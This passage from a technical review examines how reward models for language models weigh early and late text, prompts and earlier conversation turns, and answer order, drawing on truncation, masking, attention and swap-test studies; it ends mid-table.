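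The distance between the two representations also limits the penalty for an error. Since D(p) = w · (h_correct(p) − h_error(p)), its size can't exceed the length of w times that distance. If an early error barely changes the final hidden state, the score can barely change either, and a training pair with that error will barely change the linear layer. The reward model could therefore continue to under-penalize early errors even if the training data contained as many early errors as late ones, unless updates to the language model made early errors change the final state more.

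Before training a reward model, researchers could check this by running the base language model on the copies from an error-insertion test and measuring the distance between each pair's final hidden states. If early errors produced much smaller distances than late ones, researchers could train one reward model with the ordinary loss and another with NormBT on the same pairs. A smaller difference between early and late errors under NormBT would suggest that unequal update sizes contribute to the position effect.

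## Where chosen and rejected responses differ in preference data

Huang and colleagues' explanation of the needle test rests on the claim that, in training data, the two members of a preference pair differ mostly late in the text. Whether this is true depends on how developers build the pairs and on whether "late" refers to the whole input or only to the response.

### How datasets build their pairs

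HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, consists of pairs of conversations between a person and an assistant. The two conversations in a pair are identical except for the assistant's last reply, so when the conversation is long, the difference comes near the end of the input.

UltraFeedback and Skywork's collection mostly pair responses that were written separately for the same prompt. These responses can differ from the first word, although two language models may start with the same stock phrase.

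Developers can also create a pair by changing one passage in a copy of a response, as in the needle test. The two texts are identical up to the edit, and whoever makes the edit chooses where they differ. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes a related method for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The method compares a failed attempt at a task with a successful one, finds the point where they diverge, and builds a pair there. A filter discards pairs in which the successful attempt contained a wrong action before that point or the rejected action was correct. The method produced only 161 pairs, which suggests why large general collections rely on separately written responses.

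### Measured divergence points

Wang and Hegde measured the ratio of prompt length to response length in six datasets, because sharing the prompt saves more computation when the prompt is long. If the ratio is r, the prompt takes up the first r/(1 + r) of the input, so two inputs with the same prompt can't differ before that point.

| Dataset | Type of task | Median ratio of prompt to response | Share of the input taken up by the prompt |
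|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | Summarisation | 11.14 | 92% |
| Tulu-HelpSteer | Single-turn chat | 6.34 | 86% |
| MetaMath-DPO | Mathematics | 3.91 | 80% |
| HH-RLHF | Multi-turn chat | 2.15 | 68% |
| Capybara | Multi-turn chat | 1.59 | 61% |
| UltraFeedback | Single-turn chat | 0.42 | 30% |

In a typical TLDR pair, the two inputs can differ only in the last 8% of the text. Pairs in some datasets therefore differ mostly late, if position is measured over the whole input. This pattern does not fit Skywork's collection well, which was used to train the classifier in the needle test. The prompt makes up only about 15% of an average input in that collection.

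The table shows the earliest point at which two inputs can differ, but the actual point may come later. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) gives a partial measurement for HH-RLHF. The project trained probes, small classifiers that use a language model's hidden states, on conversations cut off after 384 tokens. After the cut, 649 of the 8,000 held-out pairs (8.1%) were identical. The full texts were also identical in 34 of these pairs, so the other 615, about one in 13 of all held-out pairs, first differed after token 384.

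A reward model trained with the same limit would learn nothing from those 615 pairs. Identical inputs produce identical final hidden states, so the score gap and the gradient are both zero. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens still left 68 identical pairs in the project's test data. Cutting long conversations at the front instead keeps the replies but loses the beginning.

No one appears to have published similar figures for positions within the response. They would be easy to compute but not very informative for separately written responses, which can differ from the first few words for reasons unrelated to quality. For example, one essay might begin "France is a country in western Europe" and the other "France, officially the French Republic". It would be more useful to measure how much of a response a model needs to predict the label.

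### Training on the beginning of each response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) made such a measurement by cutting off the ends of responses before training. They illustrate their hypothesis with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. One response opens with the answer 9.9 and the other with 9.11, and each then compares the digits to justify its answer. The first sentence is enough to tell which response is better.

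The researchers kept only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens in each response. They trained a classifier reward model on each version of the data with the Bradley-Terry loss, starting from gemma-2b-it, a small Google language model, and tested all the models on RewardBench. The three main datasets were Skywork's second collection, UltraFeedback and a mixture of about 80,000 pairs from the RLHFlow project. A fourth, SHP, served as a control because people wrote both its responses and its labels. The table gives overall RewardBench accuracy in percent.

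| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP (human-written) | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Discarding the second half of every response led to a drop of at most 0.6 points. Keeping only the first quarter led to a drop of about 6 points for Skywork, 10 each for UltraFeedback and RLHFlow, and 3 for SHP.

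The human-written responses in SHP showed at least as little dependence on their second halves as model-written ones, which suggests that the pattern is not just a by-product of how language models write. A language model produces each word based on the words before it, so a bad start could lower the quality of everything that follows. However, the models trained on SHP scored only 54% to 56% on Reasoning, whatever the length of the training responses, so the comparison provides little evidence about that category.

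Qi and colleagues also trained separate reward models on UltraFeedback's ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, and tested them on data from the same collection. Average accuracy was 88% with full responses, 88.25% with the first half, 79.5% with the first fifth and 70.5% with the first tenth. Accuracy on truthfulness was still 81% with the first fifth but dropped to 64% with the first tenth, perhaps because such a short opening often contains few factual claims.

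### Do shorter responses improve the reward model?

Qi and colleagues also argue that cutting responses short can improve a reward model by removing noise, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the first half of a response is enough.

For Skywork, the improvement is at most half a point, and it depends on how one combines the four RewardBench categories. Qi and colleagues do not explain how they calculated their published totals, which are not the plain averages of the category scores. The plain averages fall slightly, from 75.9% for full responses to 75.7% for the first half and 75.2% for the first 40%. Differences this small could also be chance. When Xie and colleagues trained reward models with five random seeds, their estimate of an improvement on Reasoning had an uncertainty of about 2 points.

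The stable Skywork total also combines large changes in opposite directions. With the first 40% of each response, accuracy on Chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on Reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. Some of the rise may reflect a weak starting point. Xie and colleagues trained the same base model with the ordinary loss on full responses from the same collection and reached 77.5% on Reasoning, about what Qi and colleagues obtained with half-length responses.

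RLHFlow shows the largest gain, 6.2 points with half-length responses, and it comes from a single category. Reasoning accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, while the other three categories changed by 2.5 points or less and their average fell from 69.3% to 68.3%. If the second half of a response were mostly noise, removing it should improve accuracy in several categories and datasets, but Reasoning accuracy fell slightly for UltraFeedback and SHP. The jump seems more likely to come from something specific to the RLHFlow data or to that training run, though Qi and colleagues don't explain it.

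### Results for language models trained on pairs

The study also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO assigns each response y to a prompt x an implicit score,

score = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the response, π_ref is the probability that a fixed reference model (usually the model before this training) assigns to it, and β is a constant. DPO puts the two scores into the same pairwise loss that reward models use, so training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

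Qi and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on full and shortened responses from Skywork's collection. GPT-4o then compared answers from the original and trained models with those of a standard baseline model. The original model's length-corrected win rate was 21.45%. Training on full responses raised it to 24.90%, and training on only the first half of each response raised it to 25.19%. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.13%, no better than the original model.

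The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit score can also be computed for an unfinished response. Qi and colleagues did this with a model that others had trained with DPO. The scores agreed with the labels more often as they included more of each response, but the opening alone already predicted the labels well. An ordinary classifier reward model can't be used this way because it gives a usable score only at the last token.

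In another experiment, they compared the next-word probabilities of the DPO model with those of its reference model. The probabilities differed most in the first few tokens of a response and grew more alike after that. This is consistent with a signal concentrated early in the response, but it is weak evidence that later text matters less, because almost any model will continue refusing once a response has started with a refusal. The later text may still determine whether the refusal is polite, accurate or useful.

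In the published workshop version of the study, Qi and colleagues similarly caution that DPO itself may have trouble learning preferences beyond the first tokens. If so, cutting the data would do little harm even if the later text contained useful information. This objection applies less to the reward models, which don't use the DPO loss.

### Length as a surviving cue

Cutting every response to the same percentage of its length preserves the ratio between the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response has 600 tokens and the rejected one has 400, their first halves have 300 and 200 tokens, and their first quarters have 150 and 100, so the chosen response is always 50% longer. A reward model could learn to prefer longer responses from any of these versions without using the content of the opening.

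Reward models pick up this preference. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 language model outputs with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and found a strong correlation between length and score. They suspect that the data's labellers tended to favour longer answers. A longer answer may also be more complete, so the correlation does not show that every long answer scored too high.

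Length differences are also common in data that language models label. In the long-form benchmark of Huang and colleagues, chosen responses average 3,208 tokens and rejected ones 2,741. The relative gap is largest for answers based on retrieved documents, where chosen responses are about 55% longer (995 versus 640 tokens), and smallest for reasoning, at about 5% (6,182 versus 5,878). Huang and colleagues argue that detail is a real advantage in long-form writing, so the gap need not be a bias. But a model could still use length as a shortcut for judging quality.

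Cutting responses by percentage causes a second problem. Where the cut falls depends on the length of the whole response, including text that the reward model never receives. The length of the shortened response therefore gives information about the length of the missing part, so Qi and colleagues' results don't show how well a model could do with the opening words alone.

Their formal definition of the hypothesis avoids both problems because it cuts responses after a fixed number of tokens, whereas the reward model experiments cut them by percentage. Cutting both responses after 150 tokens would remove the length difference in every pair where both are at least that long. Another option is to keep the percentages and use only pairs with responses of about equal length. If accuracy stayed high in either test, the openings themselves would have to contain the signal.

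Length probably doesn't explain everything. In the example about 9.11 and 9.9, the two responses are almost the same length, and the first sentence is enough to tell which is better. Responses from different language models may also differ in style from the first line. Huang and colleagues report that many chosen responses in their benchmark came from proprietary models, while the rejected ones came mostly from smaller models. If training data have a similar composition, a reward model could often choose correctly by identifying from the opening which kind of model wrote the response.

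### The missing test with the last half

Qi and colleagues always kept the beginning of each response. None of their runs kept only the last half. Their results therefore show that early text is sufficient to train a reward model of about the same accuracy, but they can't show that the signal is concentrated there. Suppose that the evidence of quality lies in only one half of each response, or else that each half contains all of it:

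| Where the evidence lies | Trained on first halves | Trained on last halves |
|---|---|---|
| First half only | Accurate | Near chance |
| Last half only | Near chance | Accurate |
| Both halves | Accurate | Accurate |

The published results rule out the second row for these datasets, unless length explains the accuracy, but they fit the first and third rows equally well. The third is plausible because many differences between separately written responses run through the whole text. For example, an answer that is rude or in the wrong language is usually that way throughout.

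In Zang's masking test, the last fifth of the text was also usually enough for his reward model to identify the better response. If both results held for the same data, either end of a response would be enough by itself. But the results come from different models, and Zang removed text at test time, while Qi and colleagues removed it before training.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* uses probes to make a small comparison of the two directions on HH-RLHF. Accuracy, with identical pairs counted as half correct, rounded to 60.6% whether the first or the last 384 tokens of each conversation were kept. This can't replace the missing test, because neither cut changed most of the texts. The median length in HH-RLHF is only 186 tokens by Wang and Hegde's count.

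A third control would remove tokens at random. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this control in a study of word choice. The study split each response in a sample of HH-RLHF into its very common words and everything else, then scored the fragments with PairRM, an existing model that compares two responses. The rankings of the fragments without common words agreed with the human labels 61.4% of the time, and these fragments retained much more of the preference signal than the common words did. The study also deleted the same number of tokens at random to show how much of the effect comes from having less text.

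The same design would work for position. Researchers could train one reward model on the first half of each response, another on the last half, and a third on randomly chosen sentences that make up half the text. If all three models did equally well, the signal would be spread through the response. If the model trained on first halves did clearly better than the one trained on random sentences, the beginning would contain more than its share of the signal.

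### Early signals and late sensitivity

Even with these gaps, the truncation study counts against the idea that chosen and rejected responses start out alike and differ mainly towards the end. If they did, reward models trained on only the first halves should have been much worse. Skywork's collection is the most relevant case because the needle test's classifier came from it, and there the first halves were enough for training. This agrees with Nikulkov's result for partial responses from the same collection.

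The labels may also favour early text because annotators may not read to the end. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked the mouse movements of people comparing the responses in 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs, with three people per pair. It notes that someone can reasonably decide after looking at only a small share of the words, for example when one response is far too long. If annotators often stop reading early, an error in the last paragraph will have little effect on their choice, and a reward model will learn little about late errors from the labels.

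This evidence makes it harder to attribute the classifier's advantage on late errors to the preference data, but the findings do not contradict each other. The truncation study measures whether part of a response is enough to predict the label, while the needle test measures whether a model detects one wrong sentence in an otherwise identical text. A reward model can do well on ordinary pairs based on tone, format and completeness, which are the same in both copies of a needle test. Training on pairs with strong early signals of this kind therefore won't necessarily make the model sensitive to an early factual error.

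Cutting the second half of a 500-token response also moves the scoring token, which then comes right after token 250. A reward model that relied heavily on text near the scoring token could therefore learn just as easily from the first halves. The truncation study shows that the early text contains useful information, but it doesn't show that a model trained on full responses uses it.

"Early" also means very different distances from the scoring token in the two experiments. The first word of an average Skywork response is only about 500 tokens from the scoring token, a distance that spans just the last 7% of an 8,000-token response in the needle test. A classifier could therefore use the openings of its training responses well and still miss early errors in much longer texts.

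When the same information appears at both ends of a response, the pairwise loss doesn't determine which end a model will use. Suppose the final hidden state contains one number for the quality of the opening and another for the quality of the ending. The opening is the more reliable guide because it is better in the chosen response in 90% of training pairs, while the ending is better in only 70%. But information about the opening reaches the scoring token at half strength, so a difference in quality changes the opening's number by 0.5, compared with 1 for the ending.

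The average difference between the chosen and rejected responses is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 for the opening and 1 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.4 for the ending. If the linear layer starts with weights of zero, the first training step therefore gives both numbers the same weight. An error in the opening then lowers the score by half as much as an equally serious error in the ending, even though the opening better predicted which response was chosen in the training data.

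Longer training would correct this. If the two signals are independent, the loss is lowest when a difference in the opening changes the score by ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 and a difference in the ending changes it by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.8. The early error would then count for more. Developers often stop after one pass through the data, so a real reward model could end up anywhere between these two states. The example also assumes that the signal from late text is stronger at the scoring token. This is plausible for models with a pretrained preference for recent text, but no one seems to have measured it in a reward model.

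### Varying the place of the difference

The most direct test of what the data contribute would vary only where the two responses in each training pair differ. A researcher could build three training sets from the same responses and wrong sentences, placing the wrong sentence in the first quarter of the response in one set, in the last quarter in another, and at a random place in the third. The chosen response in each pair would have a correct sentence of the same length in the same place, so the reward model could not use length as a cue. The researcher would then train a reward model on each set and run the same error-insertion test on all three.

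If the data cause the position effect, the model trained on early errors should catch early errors best, and the model trained on late errors should do best near the end. If all three models do better near the end, the cause is more likely to be the architecture or pretraining. Pairs that differ in a single sentence tend to produce weak updates, so the comparison would also need a check on whether early errors change the final hidden state less than late ones. If they do, the model trained on early errors would learn less from the same number of pairs, and its poor results would be weak evidence about the data.

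No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for reward models. The work on tool-calling agents comes closest, since it builds each pair around the exact point where two attempts diverge. But it doesn't control where that point falls, and it uses the pairs to train the agent through DPO rather than a reward model.

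## How much the prompt and earlier turns count

A reward model has to do more than catch errors in a response. It also has to judge the response against the prompt, because a good answer to one question can be a bad answer to another. In chat data the prompt is often a whole conversation, so the model also has to consider what the user wrote several messages earlier. Dou and colleagues argue that reward models largely fail to do this, based mainly on one they built from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on HH-RLHF.

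### Removing the conversation

Dou and colleagues deleted increasing amounts of the conversation from the start, kept the full response, and measured how often the model ranked validation pairs correctly. Accuracy was about 72.0% with the whole conversation, 71.88% without the first half, 68.48% without the first 90%, and 61.84% without the first 97%. They conclude that the model learned a shortcut and relies mostly on the response.

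The last figure fits that conclusion badly, because a model that ignored the conversation would have lost no accuracy. Removing the first 90% of the conversation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and removing the next 7% lowered it by another 6.6. By Wang and Hegde's figures, a typical HH-RLHF input has about 127 tokens before the response, so a 90% cut leaves about 13 tokens and a 97% cut about 4. A short final question can fit in 13 tokens but usually not in 4, so the model seems to depend much more on the user's last message than on earlier turns.

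Dou and colleagues took conversations of more than 300 tokens, divided each into ten equal segments, and asked GPT-4o whether each segment mattered for judging the two responses. Relevant segments occurred throughout the conversations but were more common near the end, so giving early turns less weight may be a sensible thing to learn from this data. The researchers suspect that the imbalance teaches reward models to neglect the context. It could well explain why early turns get little weight, but it doesn't explain neglect of the prompt as a whole, because the relevant segments near the end are part of the prompt too.

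A reward model that gives early turns little weight does harm when an early turn determines which response is better. Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy in the first message and asks for a snack recipe five messages later. If such conversations are rare, a model that misses the allergy will still have good average accuracy. A direct test would keep two recipes fixed, one with peanuts and one without, and move the sentence about the allergy from the first message to the last. Deleting text from the front can't replace this test because it doesn't show whether the model uses early turns when they matter.

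### How much accuracy the conversation can add

A small drop in accuracy can mean that the model ignores useful information in the conversation, or that the conversation adds little to what the response already shows. Responses often reveal the question. Anyone who reads "The capital of France is Paris" can guess what the user asked. A rude answer is also usually worse than a polite one, whatever the question was.

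Suppose a perfect judge, limited only by label noise, would agree with 76% of the labels after reading the whole conversation and 72% after reading only the responses. A reward model whose accuracy falls from 72.0% to 68.5% under the same change would lose almost as much as the perfect judge, which would suggest that it uses nearly all the useful information in the prompt and earlier turns. If the perfect judge fell from 76% to 55%, the same 3.5-point drop would suggest that the model uses little of that information. Dou and colleagues don't estimate how a perfect judge would score, so their masking curve is consistent with both cases.

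Training a second reward model on the responses alone would give an estimate of how much the conversation adds. If that model reached 68%, the conversation would be adding only about 4 points for a model of this kind. Unlike the second model, the original was not trained on inputs without a conversation, so some of its 10-point drop at 97% may come from unfamiliar inputs that begin mid-sentence.

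*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) offers indirect evidence on how much predicting preference labels depends on the prompt. It uses a decoder trained to recover the prompt from a response, and tests whether the prompt is easier to recover from the preferred response. The decoder picked the preferred response over a stylistic rewrite of it in roughly 80% of cases. But its accuracy in picking between chosen and rejected responses stayed near chance (50%) however much training data it had. Both responses in a pair usually address the same question, so checking whether a response is on topic seldom helps to predict the label. Checking whether it is correct may still require the prompt, as in the graph problems that Razin and colleagues used.

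### What the attention map shows

Dou and colleagues also cite the attention map of their model as evidence that it neglects the conversation. The map gives the share of attention that went to the two special tokens, to each fifth of the conversation, and to the response. Adding up the five parts of the conversation gives these totals:

| Layers | Special tokens | Conversation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
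| 1–4 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 5–8 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 9–12 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 13–16 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 17–20 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 21–24 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 25–28 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The conversation and the response both get small shares, averaging 0.15 and 0.10 respectively. The conversation gets the larger share in five of the seven groups of layers. The share for each part of the conversation looks small mainly because the map splits the conversation into five columns and shows the response as one.

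In a typical HH-RLHF input, the conversation is about 2.15 times as long as the response. Accounting for this difference, the response gets about 1.5 times as much attention per token as the conversation. This is a mild preference for the response, far from the near-total neglect of the conversation that the raw map suggests. The last fifth of the conversation gets an average attention of about 0.05, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for each of the other four fifths, which agrees with the masking results.

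A second map looks similar. It covers conversations from the RMB benchmark, which the model was not trained on, and the average attention weight is about 0.14 for the conversation and 0.12 for the response. Neither map establishes how much the conversation affects the score, because averaged attention weights don't measure that effect.

### Changing what the user asked for

Editing the conversation avoids the problem of missing text. In one example from Dou and colleagues, a user planning a plant-based diet asks for tips on switching, and the response recommends meal preparation and varied whole foods. The reward model scored it 3.06. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that the user asked how to reduce their environmental impact. The same response no longer answered the question, but its score fell only to 2.91.

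Another example is harder to interpret. A user wants a laptop for work and web browsing, and the response lists three gaming laptops. The response scored 1.52 when the user's last message asked for laptops "suitable for everyday office work" and 2.36 when that message only asked for a few more laptops. Dou and colleagues call the higher score unreasonable because the user had explained earlier what the laptop was for. They present the case as neglect of the context, but the score rose when the last message no longer mentioned office work, as one would expect from a model that relies on the last message and gives earlier ones little weight.

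Scores for different prompts are also hard to compare, because the pairwise loss lets a model add any constant to the scores of all answers to the same prompt. In the earlier toy example, "Paris" scores 3 and "Rome" scores 1 with the question about France. With the question about Italy, "Paris" scores −3 and "Rome" scores −1. The score of "Paris" falls by 6 points, but the score of "Rome" also falls, by 2. Ranking depends on the gap between them, which changes by 4 points, from 2 to −2. If the model added 6 points to every answer about Italy, the score of "Paris" would be the same for both questions, and the model would still rank both pairs correctly. A nearly constant score, as in the diet example, therefore doesn't prove by itself that the model neglects the prompt.

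In practice these constants carry some information about quality, even though the training loss doesn't require them to. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) had reward models pick the best 30% of responses from a pool that covered many prompts. It then repeated the selection after subtracting, for each prompt, the model's average score on a separate set of responses to it. This leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged and removes differences in level between prompts. The selected responses became less helpful for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was 0.26 points for the Skywork classifier from the needle test. The diet example is therefore weak evidence rather than no evidence.

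Comparing two responses under each prompt is safer, because any constant the prompt adds to both scores cancels. Dou and colleagues did this with the RPR dataset, in which the same question appears in two scenarios that call for opposite choices between the same two responses. Their model changed its preference correctly in 19% of cases and kept the same preference in the other 81%. A model that keeps its preference is right in one scenario and wrong in the other, so about 60% of its choices were correct (19% plus half of 81%). A model that ignored the scenario would get 50%.

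This is much better evidence of neglect than the attention map. The main limitation is that the reward model was trained only on HH-RLHF, which was not designed to teach a model that a change of scenario can reverse a preference. The result is close to the 64.7% that a Skywork classifier reached on the comparable test in *RMGAP*, although the two tests use different prompts and responses.

### Masking the whole input

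Zang's masking test used the same dataset and a similar 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and accuracy held up until about 80% of the text was gone. But he removed text from the front of the whole input, which includes the response. The conversation takes up about 68% of a typical HH-RLHF input, so removing 80% deletes the whole conversation and more than a third of the response.

This is hard to reconcile with the other masking curve. Dou and colleagues' model lost about 10 points when 97% of the conversation was missing and the response was complete, while Zang's model apparently lost little when the conversation and part of the response were missing. The studies may have removed the text in different ways. The mix of lengths also matters, because an 80% cut leaves some of the conversation in place when the response is very short. Until someone repeats both tests on one model, it's unclear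 how much the accuracy of a reward model trained on HH-RLHF depends on the conversation.

Both studies also compared attention in correct and incorrect verdicts. Zang found abrupt increases in attention to late segments when the model was wrong. Dou and colleagues divided RMB conversations into ten segments and found a similar pattern. Averaged over layers, the first two segments got 26% of the attention within the conversation in correct verdicts and 17% in incorrect ones, while the last segment got 16% and 20%, respectively.

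The maps from Dou and colleagues show that attention was spread further towards the start of the conversation in correct verdicts. They interpret this as more attention to the conversation when the model is right, but the maps can't show that, because the shares in each row add up to about one within the conversation. A model that doubled its attention to every part of the conversation would produce the same map.

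The two comparisons also don't show that late attention causes mistakes, since difficult pairs could produce both. Suppose two responses differ only in a technical detail in the last sentence. The scoring token may attend strongly to that sentence because it contains the only difference, and the model may get the pair wrong because the detail is hard to judge. Spreading the attention more evenly would then make the verdict worse. To test for a causal effect, a researcher would have to change the attention weights on the same pairs, for example by reducing the weight on late tokens where the model was wrong, and check whether it got more of those pairs right. Both studies also trained reward models to attend differently, which comes closer to such an intervention.

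### Mathematical solutions without the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question from the input to reward models for mathematics. The models included two process reward models from Skywork and two Llama models, one that scores complete solutions and one that scores individual steps. For the process models, the researchers used the score of the last step.

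The first set of experiments measured how much a solution's score changed, in either direction, when part of the input was removed. The researchers sampled 32 solutions per question and scored them with the smaller Skywork model. Removing the question generally changed the score least. Removing the last half of the steps often changed it more than removing the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed it most.

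On two test sets, removing the question also changed the ranking of solutions less than removing the first half of the steps did. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent and hardly check whether it answers the question.

They also measured the practical effect with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four test sets.

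| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | Skywork 7B, N = 16 | Llama, complete solutions, N = 8 | Llama, individual steps, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Complete input | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
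| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

The published Skywork 7B averages for the last two rows, 64.5 and 64.7, don't match the published scores on the four test sets, so the table uses recalculated averages.

Removing the question did little harm with the Skywork models, but selection helped little there anyway. The smaller one added only 2.1 points to the language model's own result. A difference of half a point could easily be noise, since an 85% score on 500 test problems has a standard error of 1.6 points. Selection helped much more with the Llama models, and the question mattered more there. The model that scores complete solutions added 10.4 points with the complete input and lost 3.0 of them without the question, about as much as it lost without the first half of the steps. That loss is more than a quarter of the benefit, though Xu and colleagues call it minor.

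The last row shows that these models don't ignore the question, because a question from another problem did more harm than a missing one. It made selection with either Llama model slightly worse than no selection and removed nearly all of Skywork 7B's gain.

Removing a question can be harmless because solutions tend to repeat it. Suppose a problem asks how many eggs there are in 3 rows of 4 plus 5 loose eggs, and the solution reads "3 rows of 4 make 12 eggs, and the 5 loose ones bring the total to 17". A reward model can check this arithmetic without the question. If the question instead mentions 6 rows, the same solution is wrong, and a good reward model should score it much lower. Xu and colleagues found that replacing the numbers in a question with random ones produced the largest score changes, especially on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. They see this as sensitivity to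 consistency, but comparing the numbers in the solution with those in the question is part of checking whether the solution answers it.

Testing a reward model with a missing prompt is thus different from testing it with a wrong one, and the masking curves for HH-RLHF cover only missing prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski propose a fuller set of comparisons, in which the model scores each response with its own prompt, one generic instruction, wrong prompts, and three paraphrases of the right prompt. A model that uses the prompt well should give a response lower scores with wrong prompts and nearly the same score with paraphrases.

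The larger effect of the last steps is weak evidence of a preference for late text. The last half of a solution usually contains the final answer, so removing it takes away more than removing an equal amount of earlier text. The effect also wasn't larger for every model, as the Llama model for complete solutions did slightly better without the last half than without the first.

These experiments do bear on the role of preference pairs, because the reward models learned from labels that mark a single solution as right or wrong. With r for the predicted probability that a solution is correct and z for the label (1 or 0), the loss is

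L = −[z log r + (1 − z) log(1 − r)]

A wrong solution with a score of 0.8 has a loss of 1.61 regardless of the other solutions' scores. Raising all scores for one question by the same amount therefore changes this loss, whereas the increase would cancel in a pairwise loss. Still, the Skywork models ranked solutions almost as well without the question as with it. Training on pairs can't be the whole explanation for that, and the overlap between question and solution is a likelier one. The pairwise loss could still contribute in data where responses repeat less of the prompt.

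### Short phrases that change a preference

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* found that adding a few words to the start of responses had very large effects, which would be unlikely if reward models largely ignored early text. The paper calls these words query prefixes, but the experiments added them to the responses, not the prompt. The model received the question and both responses in one input, and its preference was the difference between the scores for the two possible orders of the responses.

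The main example is a Llama 2 7B reward model trained on legal advice from Reddit, where it ranked 79% of pairs correctly. When two responses were identical except that one began with "I am a woman.", the model scored that one higher in 98.8% of cases. It also scored "I am a woman." higher than "I am a man." about 90% of the time. When the two responses were different, adding "I am a woman." to the worse one lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, to about 61%, while adding it to the better one raised accuracy by 9 points. Adding it to both changed accuracy by only 0.1 points.

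Models trained on Reddit data gave responses higher scores when the phrases were added, while models trained on HH-RLHF gave them lower scores. On data from a Reddit forum about human resources, putting "I am a man." before the better response and "I am a woman." before the worse one reduced accuracy to 47%, below chance.

Four words at the start of a response can therefore outweigh everything after them. This is evidence that reward models aren't generally insensitive to early text, but it doesn't show that the start matters more than the end, because the study never put the phrases at the end. The phrases are also conspicuous, so a model could respond strongly to "I am a woman." and still miss a wrong date in an opening paragraph, which looks like any other date. Since the phrases were part of the responses, the results don't show how much the prompt counts.

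*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) changed only the prompt, using about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. A Skywork reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. The increase was larger for responses that a language model had written for those same prompts.

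That difference changes how the responses compare with each other, as well as their individual scores. Suppose response A was written for the prompt about a man and response B for the prompt about a woman. If A scores 2.0 with the first prompt and 1.7 with the second, while B scores 1.8 and 1.6, changing one word in the prompt shrinks A's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1. The model may still use the prompt badly, since a person's race or gender is irrelevant to many of these requests and should not affect the score.

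## Order effects when several answers share one input

When a generative reward model compares two answers in one input, its verdict can depend on their order. This can't happen when a classifier scores each answer in a separate run. One reason is the causal mask, which lets the second answer's tokens attend to the first answer but not the reverse. The position encoding also places the second answer nearer to the verdict, and labels such as "A" and "B" give the model another way to tell the positions apart.

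Wang and colleagues, who traced position bias to the attention mask and the position encoding, tried blocking attention between the two answers on RewardBench. Without the block, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 67.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 66.3% when it came second. With the block, it was right 56.3% and 65.8% of the time. For Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat, the figures went from 61.4% and 59.6% to 61.3% and 52.2%. The block widened the gap between the two orders for both models, leaving Llama more accurate when the better answer came second and Qwen more accurate when it came first. Neither model had trained with such a mask, which may explain part of the change, but order effects don't require attention between the answers.

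Suppose a reward model scores answer X above answer Y by a margin q because of their content, and adds a bonus b to whichever answer comes first. The margin for X is then q + b when X comes first and q − b when it comes second. With a bonus of 0.5, X wins in either order if q is 2. If q is 0.3, the margin is 0.8 when X comes first and −0.2 when it comes second, so the winner depends on the order. Order is therefore most likely to change the result for close pairs, and the same model can look stable on an easy test set and unstable on a hard one.

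### The swap test

A swap test runs the model on every pair twice, once in each order. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which a different answer wins after the swap. *AesRM* (2026), a project on judging the look of generated videos, writes this as the share of pairs for which

sgn M(X, Y) = sgn M(Y, X)

M is positive when the model prefers the item listed first. If M has the same sign after the two items are swapped, the model has chosen the same position both times, so its preferred item has changed. By this measure, the preferred item changed for UniRM, a general pairwise reward model, on 29.9% of pairs in one video benchmark and 10.4% in another.

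Researchers also report the share of first-place wins, which is 50% for a model with no overall preference for either place. That figure can hide a great deal of instability, as in this example with 100 pairs and 200 verdicts:

| Result over the two orders | Pairs | First-place wins |
|---|---|---|
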